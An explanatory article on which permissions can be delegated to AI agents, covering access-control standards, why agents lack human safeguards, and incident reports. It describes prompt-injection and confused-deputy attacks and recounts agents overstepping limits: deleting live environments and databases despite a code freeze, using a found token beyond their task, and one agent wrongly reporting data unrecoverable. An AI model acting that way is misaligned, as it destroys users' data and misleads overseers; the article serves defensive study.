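# Which Permissions Can Be Delegated to AI Agents, and Which Should Stay with People

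## What does it mean to hand a permission to a software agent?

An AI agent is software, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions with limited human supervision. It may search a mailbox, edit documents, book a flight or change the settings of a company's servers. Most of these actions require a permission, which usually belongs to a person. Delegation means the person lets the agent exercise some of her permissions, with a record of both who acted and for whom. Letting an agent read a public calendar carries little risk, but a permission to delete a database or approve a payment may be safe with the person who holds it and unsafe with software that acts for her. Organisations, software makers and legislators have begun to decide which permissions a machine may exercise. Their vocabulary predates AI agents and comes from access control, the branch of computer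 security that deals with who may do what to which data and machines.

### Permissions, principals, roles and tokens

Many of the terms go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which explained how a computer with many users can control what each of them reads and changes. Their glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file or writing to it. "Privilege" means the same thing. A principal is the entity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. It usually stands for one person with one account, but a person might keep a second principal without access to his most valuable files, so that a slip in everyday work cannot damage them. A program can also be a principal. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "finance clerk", that an administrator assigns to everyone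 who does the same job.

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what that user may do. An employee authenticates herself by entering her password. When she then opens a folder, the system checks whether her account may read it, which is authorisation. Agents also require a distinction between having a tool and being authorised to use it. An agent's tools may include a delete function, but as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the presence of a tool shows only what the agent can call, while authorisation governs what it may do.

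A system can check authorisation in two ways. It can keep a list of authorised users for each file, or it can accept anyone who presents a valid ticket, as a lock opens for any matching key. A token is a modern ticket, a digital credential that a program presents to prove what it may do, usually limited in scope and time. Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified the weakness of tickets. It is hard to determine who is accountable when the system doesn't know how the holder got the ticket.

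Their best-known contribution is the principle of least privilege. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", because this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The principle assumes that somebody knows beforehand what the job requires, which is often difficult with an agent. Suppose an employee may read, edit and delete files on her department's shared drive, and she asks an agent to tidy it. The agent might move old drafts into an archive folder, which requires only permission to edit, or it might delete them. Either counts as tidying, and she may not learn which the agent has chosen until it is under way. How much harm a bad choice can do, and whether anyone can reconstruct it afterwards, depend on how the agent got its authority.

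### Acting with the user's own credentials

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to act as the employee. She gives it her password, lets it operate a browser where she is already signed in, or runs it as a program under her own account. The drive detects only her account, so the agent gets all her permissions, including deletion, in every folder she can reach, even those she had forgotten about when she made the request.

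The log will show that she deleted a file at two o'clock, whether she or the agent did it. Systems often log an agent's requests this way, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online login. The paper calls the result "a black hole for accountability and forensics". To cut off the agent, the employee can change her password or end all her sessions, or an administrator can suspend her account, but each measure also shuts her out.

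OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, followed this pattern. Users logged in to a site, and the browser kept the login as cookies, small files that sites use to recognise returning visitors. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) judged this insecure in *Position* because it limited users' ability to withdraw access, control permissions and audit what the agent had done.

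Security specialists call the arrangement impersonation. The standard definition comes from *RFC 8693*, an Internet Engineering Task Force specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. One party impersonates another when it has all the other's rights within a defined context and the receiving service cannot tell the two apart there. The context may be as narrow as one folder for ten minutes. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and the service can recognise that it represents someone else.

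The difference can affect a diagnosis as well as the log. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with her ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens every record to it, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a stock caveat that the physician overlooks. A portal that could recognise the agent and its limits might have asked a person to review the recording.

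### Acting with a token on the user's behalf

The employee can also keep her password and give the agent a token instead, usually through OAuth 2.0. This standard was designed for cases such as an online calendar reading a user's itinerary from an airline's website. The calendar sends the user to a login service (the authorisation server), where she signs in, reviews the access the calendar is requesting, and agrees. The server then issues a token with a defined scope of access and an expiry time, and the calendar presents it to the airline whenever it needs the data. An agent can obtain and use a token in the same way.

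On the shared drive, the employee could allow the agent to read and edit files in two folders for an hour, but not delete them. If the agent then tries to delete the drafts, the drive blocks it. Telling the agent in its instructions not to delete anything can't guarantee this, because the agent may misread the instruction or follow a prompt injection (text planted in a document that the agent treats as an instruction). South and colleagues want the firm limits placed on resources because a tricked agent can still do only what the underlying permissions allow.

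However, a token alone does not amount to delegation. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange in which a program presents one token to the authorisation server and receives another. The program must supply a "subject token", which identifies the person on whose behalf it asks, and may also supply an "actor token", which identifies the party that will act. With only the subject token, delegation is impossible and the new token merely lets the program impersonate the user. If the program supplies both, the server can issue a composite token whose main field identifies the employee and whose "act" field identifies the agent. The drive can then log that the agent moved a particular file for the employee. Issuing a composite token depends on the server and its policy, so two companies that both use tokens may have very different logs. Many tokens do identify the application that requested them,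 but South considers such a client identifier too uninformative to serve as an agent's identity.

Agents also pass work to other agents. If the tidying agent hands some old files to a second agent for conversion, the new token can list both agents in nested "act" fields, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones inside. An investigator can use this record to trace how the work was passed on, but it has little effect on whether the drive grants access. Under the specification, services must consider only the user and the current actor when they decide on access, and treat earlier actors as information.

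Revocation is more precise than with a shared password, because the employee or an administrator can cancel the agent's token without affecting the employee's own login. The token also expires on its own, after a minute or an hour in the specification's examples. But the exchange doesn't create a tight link between the old token and the new one. Whether cancelling the first also cancels the second depends on the system, so an employee who clicks "remove access" could leave the converting agent running until its token expires.

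### Acting under an identity of its own

In the third arrangement, the agent is a principal with its own account. Companies have long given programs such accounts, known as service accounts, for jobs like nightly backups. South expects the most likely near-term pattern in business to be a service account that also records the agent's model, provider and version. Microsoft, Okta and other vendors already sell systems for managing agent identities.

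The IT department might create a tidying agent that can read and edit all of the department's folders but cannot delete anything. The drive treats the agent as a separate user and logs its actions under its own name. The log may not show which employee asked for the work unless the request includes that information. The administrator who manages the agent's account, rather than the employee, controls its access. The employee can stop using the agent but normally cannot remove it, and it may keep running after she leaves the company. South therefore treats "off-boarding" as a security function: when an organisation retires an agent, it should delete the agent's identity in every connected system, because cancelling its current credentials is not enough.

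Such an agent can also hold more permissions than the person who instructs it. A colleague who may only read the drive could ask the agent to rearrange a folder, a change he has no permission to make himself. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes one remedy, which is to check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it. Suppose the agent's account allows reading and editing in all folders, and the employee may read, edit and delete in two of them. The agent's effective authority, meaning what it can do once every limit applies, is then to read and edit in those two folders. When the colleague instructs it, the agent can only read.

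Ibrahim and Li go further, holding that agents should operate only under a user's delegation. South allows for agents that act on their own, or that switch between working independently and working for a user. The stricter rule ties every action to a named person, but it is harder to apply to a clean-up that runs every night for a whole department, because somebody would have to delegate the authority in advance and remain answerable for it long afterwards.

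Other classifications overlap with this one. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) separates direct delegation of specific permissions from delegation through an intermediary service or token. It lists temporary delegation as a further type, but expiry is better seen as a condition that an organisation can attach to any grant.

### What a verifiable delegation must show

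An outside service that receives a request from an agent needs more than the user's word that the request is legitimate. South and colleagues define authenticated delegation as an arrangement in which third parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts on behalf of a specific human user, and that it has the permissions its actions require. They add auditability to authentication and authorisation, which means all parties must be able to inspect the claims and credentials and confirm that nobody has altered them.

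Their design builds on OAuth and its login extension, OpenID Connect. It uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third is the delegation token, which the user digitally signs. It refers to the other two, for instance by a cryptographic fingerprint of each, and should include an expiry time or a location where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. It can also include limits on scope and an address for logs. Before letting the agent touch a file, the drive would check the signature, confirm that both identity tokens are genuine, and read the scope.

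The hard part of delegating a permission is writing down its scope. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what the agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which specifies the files, tools and services it may use or modify. Software can make a folder read-only, but it has no comparable way to enforce an instruction to "tidy" the folder, because "tidy" doesn't refer to a fixed set of operations. They suggest that the user describe the limits in plain language, that a language model translate them into formal rules about resources, and that the user check the rules before they take effect. In their example, a user gives an agent access to one project's directories but excludes the financial folders, and the model turns this into an explicit list. They support the proposal with argument and worked examples, and leave the reliability of the translation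 to future work. Even if the translation were perfect, the agent could still make poor choices about the files it may edit.

### Delegable and reserved privileges

A valid delegation token proves that the employee granted the agent a permission, but not that she was entitled to pass it on. A privilege is delegable if its human holder may pass it to an agent, with or without conditions, and reserved if she may exercise it herself but not pass it on. The company that owns the drive might make reading and editing delegable, allow an agent to delete only files that remain recoverable for thirty days, and reserve the power to change who else can open the drive. The employee would keep all of these permissions, since the restrictions apply only to the agent.

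Most permission systems record who may act, but not whether that person may act by proxy. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "propagation" for a principal with access to something authorising another principal to use it, and they described systems that record who may make such changes. Those records do not help when an agent works under the employee's own name, because no second principal appears. Jones and colleagues come closer with an optional field called "may_act", which names a party authorised to act for the user. The field only identifies that party, so any rule that reserves a particular action for the user has to go in the token's scope or the server's own policy.

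The omission made sense while the requests came from people. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML, another widely used login standard, all make specific assumptions about human users that don't hold for autonomous agents. One reason, according to South, is that clicking a button is a clear and auditable sign of what the user intends, whereas an agent has to infer the user's intention from loose instructions, documents or images. Microsoft and Amazon have begun to add separate rules for agents. Without such rules, a request to delete a file from the employee's account passes the same check whether she or an agent sent it.

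## Why can a permission be safe for a person and unsafe for an agent?

A permission record lists a principal, an action and a resource. It leaves out how fast the holder works, what she knows about the business and what would happen to her if she abused her access, though the administrator who granted the permission made assumptions about all three. For example, a company can let an employee delete any file on a shared drive because she deletes only a few files a week, recognises the annual accounts when she sees them and wants to keep her job. If she passes the permission to an agent, the agent can delete the same files but doesn't inherit those safeguards.

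Microsoft and AWS (Amazon's cloud-computing business) treat agents differently from people because some permissions depend on human judgment to be safe. Microsoft says many powerful functions in Entra, its identity-management system, "assume a human administrator with careful intent", so it blocks agents from roles such as Global Administrator. AWS is concerned about developers who let an agent use the developer's credentials, which often carry broad permissions. It considers those permissions acceptable for a developer because "human judgment serves as a safeguard", but an agent with the same role "operates at machine speed without human judgment".

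Six government agencies from five countries similarly warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that governance mechanisms meant for people do not always work for agents. These are engineering judgements rather than experimental results, so their weight depends on how each unwritten safeguard works and the evidence for it.

### Slowness

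A person who deletes files by hand has to find them, select them and confirm. If she is in the wrong folder, a colleague may call about a missing document before she has finished. Her slow pace happens to limit the damage to what she can do before someone notices. AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of calls to a service in seconds. It could therefore delete many more files before the colleague noticed.

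Ordinary software is as fast as an agent, and companies have let scripts delete files for decades, but engineers can limit a script's permissions in advance. As AWS explains, they can read a conventional program's source code, identify every call it will make and grant only the permissions those calls require. An agent's code shows which tools it can use, but not which ones it will use or on what. The agent therefore has something like a person's latitude but runs at a program's speed, so engineers can't determine what it will do by reviewing its code, and no one has time to step in halfway.

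Speed matters most when nobody can undo the action. An administrator can restore deleted files from a backup but cannot recall confidential documents once they are public. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a system of short-lived permissions for agents, but it does not rely on expiry alone, because a disclosure can happen in seconds. The system would either forbid an agent to hold a permission that allows such a disclosure or require a person's approval for every use.

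### Judgement about context

A developer's administrator role on AWS may allow every operation on S3, its file-storage service. AWS considers this workable because the developer decides what to delete and when, and recognises production data, the live data that customers depend on. An agent with the same role might mistake production data for temporary files and delete it during a cleanup. Or, while analysing storage costs, it might wrongly conclude that a busy data set is unused and delete it to save money. In both cases, the agent stays within its permissions and no attacker is involved.

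People draw on knowledge that nobody has recorded. An employee may know that the auditors want the folder marked "old", or that a manager who said "clear out last year's files" did not mean the contracts. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, the records of network traffic that an investigator would need after an attack. The agent does both, since its permissions allow the deletion even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group. A human administrator would probably have asked why the logs had to be deleted.

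In another of their examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require a restart. The agent has followed its instruction exactly. These scenarios are imagined and don't show how often such things happen, but they show why a list of permitted actions is a poor description of what an employer wants done.

AWS therefore advises administrators granting a permission to an agent to ask how much damage it could do if it acted outside its intended use, instead of asking what it needs to do, as they could with conventional software. An agent that only reads stored files should get permission to read them, not the full set of storage operations, even if it seems unlikely to delete anything.

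More capable models may close part of this gap, since judgement is partly skill, but skill can't make up for missing information. A model that wasn't given the email about the audit cannot take the audit into account, whereas the employee who received it may remember it at the right moment.

### Permissions that people hold but do not use

Employees gather permissions as they change jobs and projects, and most of the surplus does no harm because they never use it. Parkinson and his co-authors make this point with two figures. In one company's analysis of cloud systems, identities used only 1% of their permissions. On GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows had more privileges than they needed. Both figures are older than the October 2026 paper, and neither measures employees alone.

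The 1% comes from a Microsoft blog post of 30 March 2023 (Microsoft, 2023) summarising the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). The report drew on more than 500 risk assessments across the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. Its "identities" include both people and workloads (applications, virtual machines and scripts), and workloads outnumbered people ten to one. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions for 90 days, so dormant accounts probably explain much of the gap. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the result, because the report recommends its own product for finding and removing unused permissions.

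Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that in 2023, people used a slightly smaller share of their permissions than software workloads did. Workloads used 3% of theirs, while people and workloads together used 2%. The report counted some 51,000 different permissions and classed half of them as high-risk, meaning misuse could leak data or disrupt a service.

Other counts differ. According to Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions they had. The security company Permiso put the share used at 5.3% across all users and roles for 2022, according to the security news site Dark Reading. The share in use therefore ranges from about 1% to about 5%, depending on who counts and what they include. All the figures come from companies in the security business, but in every count the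 great majority of permissions go unused.

GitHub's 99.8% figure dates from 2022 and is based on workflows that researchers collected up to July 2021. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, such as when someone submits new code. At that time, every workflow received by default a token that could change the whole repository (the store of a project's code), so the figure largely reflects a default setting. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged. That June, GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access without needing it. The figure is good evidence of how far a careless default can spread, but it isn't evidence about people and no longer describes GitHub's defaults.

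An agent may use a spare permission that a person might leave unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which an agent can complete each task with any of several tools, some of which carry more privilege than others. Across its 544 scenarios, agents built on 6 of 11 language models picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The study examined both agents that chose the more powerful tool immediately and agents that turned to it after a lesser tool had failed temporarily. An employee who gets an error message may try again or ask a colleague, and she may not know that she has a more powerful option, whereas an agent is given a list of its tools.

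*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested the effect of labelling each tool with its privilege, using the same scenarios on eight models. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved them. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the content of the labels. On most models, however, labels alone mainly delayed the problem, because the agent tried the standard tools first and then escalated to more privileged ones. Adding an explicit instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. With the strongest combination of model and prompt, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

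Both experiments used simulated tools and tasks that a low-privilege tool could always complete, so the percentages do not predict behaviour in a real office. But the results undermine the assumption that an unneeded permission will go unused. An employee may forget that she can delete the customer database, while an agent with the same permission may try using it when it runs into an error.

### Hidden instructions and the confused deputy

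Programs misused their authority long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* recounts an episode from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. According to UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler also updated the system's billing file, which customers had no permission to change. A customer could name the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system would let the output overwrite the billing records.

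The access check worked as intended, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that had installed it, and it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. His subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", indicates the remedy he favoured. A capability is a ticket for one resource. If customers had to supply a ticket for the output file instead of just its name, they couldn't direct the compiler to a file they couldn't open themselves.

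Language models bring the problem back in a form that is harder to fix. In December 2025 the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged developers to think of prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". An agent that reads an email receives its user's instructions and the email's contents as one stream of text, and the model has no built-in boundary between the two. Web developers faced a similar attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into an online form. They can stop it by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately. According to an NCSC expert quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, prompt injection may never be fixed as completely. Developers can scan for attacks or train a model to prioritize its instructions, but some risk remains. The same expert said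 in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case" for language models.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrate the danger with an ordinary task. A programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one public repository. Issues are problem reports that outsiders can write. The task requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository, but the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the programmer can reach. In 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. Each step was within the user's permissions. A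 token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

The broad token would be less dangerous if the programmer used it herself. If she read an issue that told her to publish her employer's private code, she would be unlikely to obey. People do fall for fraudulent emails, but a fraudster has to persuade each victim, and a suspicious victim can telephone the supposed sender. Text that deceives one agent, however, will probably deceive others that run on the same model. Narrowing each permission does not remove the danger entirely. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that permissions that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

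A confused deputy can also hinder an investigation. The six agencies imagine a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker gains control of a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the audit log as a trusted agent's usual work, which delays detection.

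### Fear of sanction

A clerk who refunds money to a friend risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution. Her employer may rely on that risk more than on any technical barrier, since she needs the refund permission to do her job.

Some designers of access-control systems relied on users' fear of punishment or audits. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa review two decades of proposals for giving employees a risk budget and deducting from it when they use sensitive access. A scheme from 2010 punished users who exhausted their budgets. Another, from 2012 and 2013, let the budget expire at the end of each round and deducted more for powerful roles. Its designers expected people to choose roles that used less of the budget, because anyone who used it up quickly was more likely to be audited.

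The reviewers want to reuse these budgets for agents but recognise that the incentive would disappear, because "an agent has no fear of audit". In their version, a separate program issues the permissions and withdraws any extra ones when the budget runs out, whatever the agent does. Developers can train a model to use less of a budget, and the reviewers also propose showing the agent how much of it each permission would use. That may influence the agent's choices, but it still has no salary, professional licence or liberty to lose.

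The person who delegated the task does have those things to lose. But her caution applies mainly when she writes the instruction, and she may never see the hundreds of actions that follow. It is hard to say how much protection disappears with personal liability, since fear of punishment never prevented honest mistakes. Parkinson and his co-authors argue that some protection is lost but don't measure how much.

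### An invented example: refunds

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how these differences affect the size of a loss. A clerk issues 40 refunds a day of £200 each and gets 1% of them wrong. An agent with the same permission issues 48,000 a day and gets 0.2% wrong. In both cases someone notices the errors after one day, and the company never recovers the money. The expected loss is the number of refunds per day, times the value of each, times the share that are wrong, times the number of days until someone notices.

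| Who issues the refunds | Refunds per day | Share wrong | Wrong refunds expected | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clerk | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | £80 |
| Agent without a cap | 48,000 | 0.2% | 96 | £19,200 |
| Agent capped at the clerk's volume | 40 | 0.2% | 0.08 | £16 |

The agent is five times as accurate as the clerk, but without a cap it loses 240 times as much because it issues 1,200 times as many refunds. To reduce the loss to £80 through accuracy alone, it could make no more than one mistake in 120,000 refunds. Faster detection would also work, but if the agent works evenly around the clock, someone would have to notice the problem within six minutes. A cap of 200 refunds a day has the same effect, and the company can enforce it in the payment system without improving the agent.

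The comparison is unfair to the agent if the company really has 48,000 refunds to make. It would need 1,200 clerks to make them, and at the same error rate they would lose £96,000 a day between them. The agent is much the better choice for that workload. The danger is in giving it a permission written for a single clerk, which had no daily limit because she could never have processed thousands of refunds.

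The table also assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong refund doesn't make another more likely. Under that assumption, on about 95% of days the agent would make between 76 and 116 mistakes and lose roughly £15,000 to £23,000, a range narrow enough that a finance department could budget for it.

Now suppose the errors have a common cause. On one day in 500, the agent misreads the returns policy and gets every refund wrong, and it makes no mistakes on the other days. Its long-run error rate is still 0.2% and its average loss £19,200 a day, but the company loses nothing on 499 days and £9.6 million on the remaining one. The cap of 40 refunds would limit the loss on that day to £8,000.

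Much weaker correlations between errors also matter at high volume. If *n* is the number of refunds, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the number of wrong refunds is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. When *ρ* is zero, the standard deviation for the uncapped agent is about 10 refunds, or £2,000. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 215 refunds, or £43,000. The same correlation makes almost no difference for the capped agent, because *n* − 1 is 39 instead of 47,999.

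An agent's errors are likely to be linked because the same model applies the same instructions to every case. If 1,200 clerks handled those cases, they would read an ambiguous policy in different ways, and some would ask a supervisor. An attacker can also cause linked errors on purpose. A customer who finds a sentence that makes the agent grant a refund can reuse it and share it with others. The 0.2% error rate was measured on ordinary customers, so it can't be used to estimate the loss from such an attack. People may notice a sudden rise in refunds sooner than scattered mistakes, but if every refund is wrong, the company loses £400,000 for each hour before someone stops the agent.

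### Was the permission too broad for the person?

If an agent could wreck a company's files with an employee's permissions, perhaps the employee should never have had those permissions. The same argument arose over an AWS outage in December 2025. The figures on unused permissions support it, and so does ordinary computer crime. A thief with the employee's password can work at the speed of a script and has no reason to fear her employer, so the unwritten safeguards against her own mistakes and temptations don't protect the company from the thief. Microsoft's 2023 report gives credential theft as a reason to remove surplus permissions, which applies whether or not the company uses agents.

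Fitting a person's permissions closely to her work is difficult because someone has to know in advance what she will need. Microsoft calls this "nearly impossible to do manually and at cloud scale". It sells software for the task and so has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because, by Microsoft's own count, the number of distinct permissions rose from about 40,000 in 2022 to 51,000 in 2023. An engineer repairing a failed server at three in the morning may need a permission she has not used for two years. If she lacks it, the server stays down until she can wake someone who can grant it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa record a related criticism of the schemes that charged employees for access, which is that a budget can discourage people from using access they need.

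Starting with narrow permissions is much less disruptive than taking broad ones away. GitHub gave new organisations read-only tokens but did not impose the change on existing ones, whose workflows might have depended on write access. An agent is usually new, so no one yet relies on its having broad permissions. Limiting the agent's permissions also does more good than limiting the employee's, because she is slower and less likely to use permissions she doesn't need. A company can therefore reasonably leave an employee's role fairly broad and give her agent a narrow one.

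The objection also fails to explain the refund example. The clerk needs her permission, since she uses it 40 times a day. It was safe because her pace limited how many refunds she issued. The better response here is to set an explicit limit for everyone. A cap of 60 refunds a day would rarely inconvenience the clerk, and it would restrain an agent or a thief equally well.

Judgement is much harder to write down as a rule than pace. No administrator can list in advance every file that looks temporary but isn't, or every customer whose case deserves a second look. If a permission was safe mainly because the person holding it knew when not to use it, a numerical cap reduces the loss but does not replace that knowledge.

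### Can an agent be the safer holder?

Some permissions may be safer with an agent than with a person. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift and has no friends to favour or debts to pay, and software can record everything it does. Each of these advantages has limits.

Part of the case for consistency is that, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa note, an agent can weigh the cost of every action without the fatigue that worsens human decisions, although they leave open whether it will use that information reliably. Consistency helps when the rule is right and the agent has understood it, but it leads to outcomes like the £9.6 million day when the agent has misunderstood the rule.

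An agent's lack of private motives matters most where the main danger is that the holder of a permission will abuse it. A clerk can send a refund to her own bank card, and an employee in human resources can look up a colleague's salary out of curiosity. An agent has no bank card and no curiosity about salaries. But an outsider can use prompt injection to make an agent act for them, and the agent that disabled security updates caused harm without any motive beyond its task. The six agencies add that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities. A company that replaces a clerk with an agent removes the temptation to steal, but it still has to guard against behaviour that nobody asked for.

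To keep good records, the company has to identify the agent separately from the employee and store the log where the agent can't change it. An agent that can write to the log files can also delete them, as in the agencies' patching example.

An agent is therefore likely to be safer than a person when a clear rule determines the right result, another system can check it, and the main weakness of the people who do the work now is fatigue or temptation. Refunds below a fixed amount meet these conditions if the warehouse has already scanned the returned goods and the payment system enforces a daily cap. Adding up payroll data also meets them if the agent can read the salaries but cannot send them anywhere. A disputed refund that depends on a customer's letter does not, because someone could easily hide an instruction to the agent in the letter. The power to delete logs or change other people's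 access does not either, because one mistake can disable the controls that would have revealed it. The six agencies are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the payroll work.

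## What has happened when agents ran with their users' permissions?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused it while using an engineer's permissions. Amazon blamed the engineer's access settings and called the agent's involvement a coincidence. Amazon and the Financial Times agree that the agent had permission to do what it did. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026 had no permission to use the systems they entered.

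### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to the service. Kiro, which can carry out a task without a person directing each step, decided to "delete and recreate the environment", that is, to remove the running system and build it again. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent work on an issue "without intervention". The employee called this outage and another, which reportedly involved the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer, "small but entirely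 foreseeable".

In a statement on 20 February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to a "misconfigured role" and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user configures it otherwise. Amazon said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, but did not say how long it lasted. It called the report of a second event "entirely false". Earlier it had said only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the two sides may disagree about what counts as an AWS event.

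Amazon is right that the permission check would have let a person delete the environment too. But a role only makes an action possible, and a person or an agent still has to choose it. An engineer trying to fix a problem in a live service would probably have looked for a smaller repair, or tried the change on a copy first, because deleting the environment would take the service away from customers until she rebuilt it, and she would have to explain why. She may not have known that her role allowed the deletion, since the role was broader than Amazon expected. This is a guess about one engineer, and people at Amazon do make serious mistakes. After several outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said that its systems had let "an engineering team user error" do more damage than it should have.

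Amazon's reply is harder to accept given AWS's advice to its own customers, which treats a developer's judgement as the safeguard on a broad role. By that reasoning, a misconfigured role is a more serious fault when an agent uses it. Access control and AI autonomy both contributed to the deletion, since the role made it possible and the agent chose to do it, but Amazon presents them as alternatives.

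Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff further training. Companies also add safeguards after human mistakes, so the timing proves little about the cause, although The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with simple user error. The choice of peer review is more informative. If an overly broad role had been the whole problem, AWS could have just narrowed the role. A reviewer also considers whether a change is wise, which restricting a role cannot do. By requiring review, AWS accepted that a single operator's judgement, whether the engineer's or her agent's, was not enough to protect a live system. AWS did not say whether agents need more review than people. The Stack points out that it also left open who counts as a "peer" and whether the rule covers an agent's access.

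A similar dispute followed the March outages. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that the reference was gone before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check either account. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem of the December event, but AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, by The Stack's count.

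### The Replit database

In an earlier case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe the program they want and an agent writes and runs it. Lemkin wrote on X that he had declared a code freeze, an explicit instruction to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also reported, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He restored it with the platform's rollback function.

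The agent was working inside Lemkin's project, where test data and live data shared one database, so its permission to change the test data also let it delete the live data. A contractor who had been told "no changes" several times would probably have stopped, or at least asked. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and no database setting enforced it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make restoring a project easier, and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because it works even when an agent ignores its user's instructions.

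### A token with more power than its owner knew

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

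Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes Crane's account of how the agent got the access it needed to delete the data. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API, including deletion. Crane wrote that Railway hadn't warned him of this, and that he would never have stored the token if he had known. The volume turned out to contain live data, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so one request deleted both.

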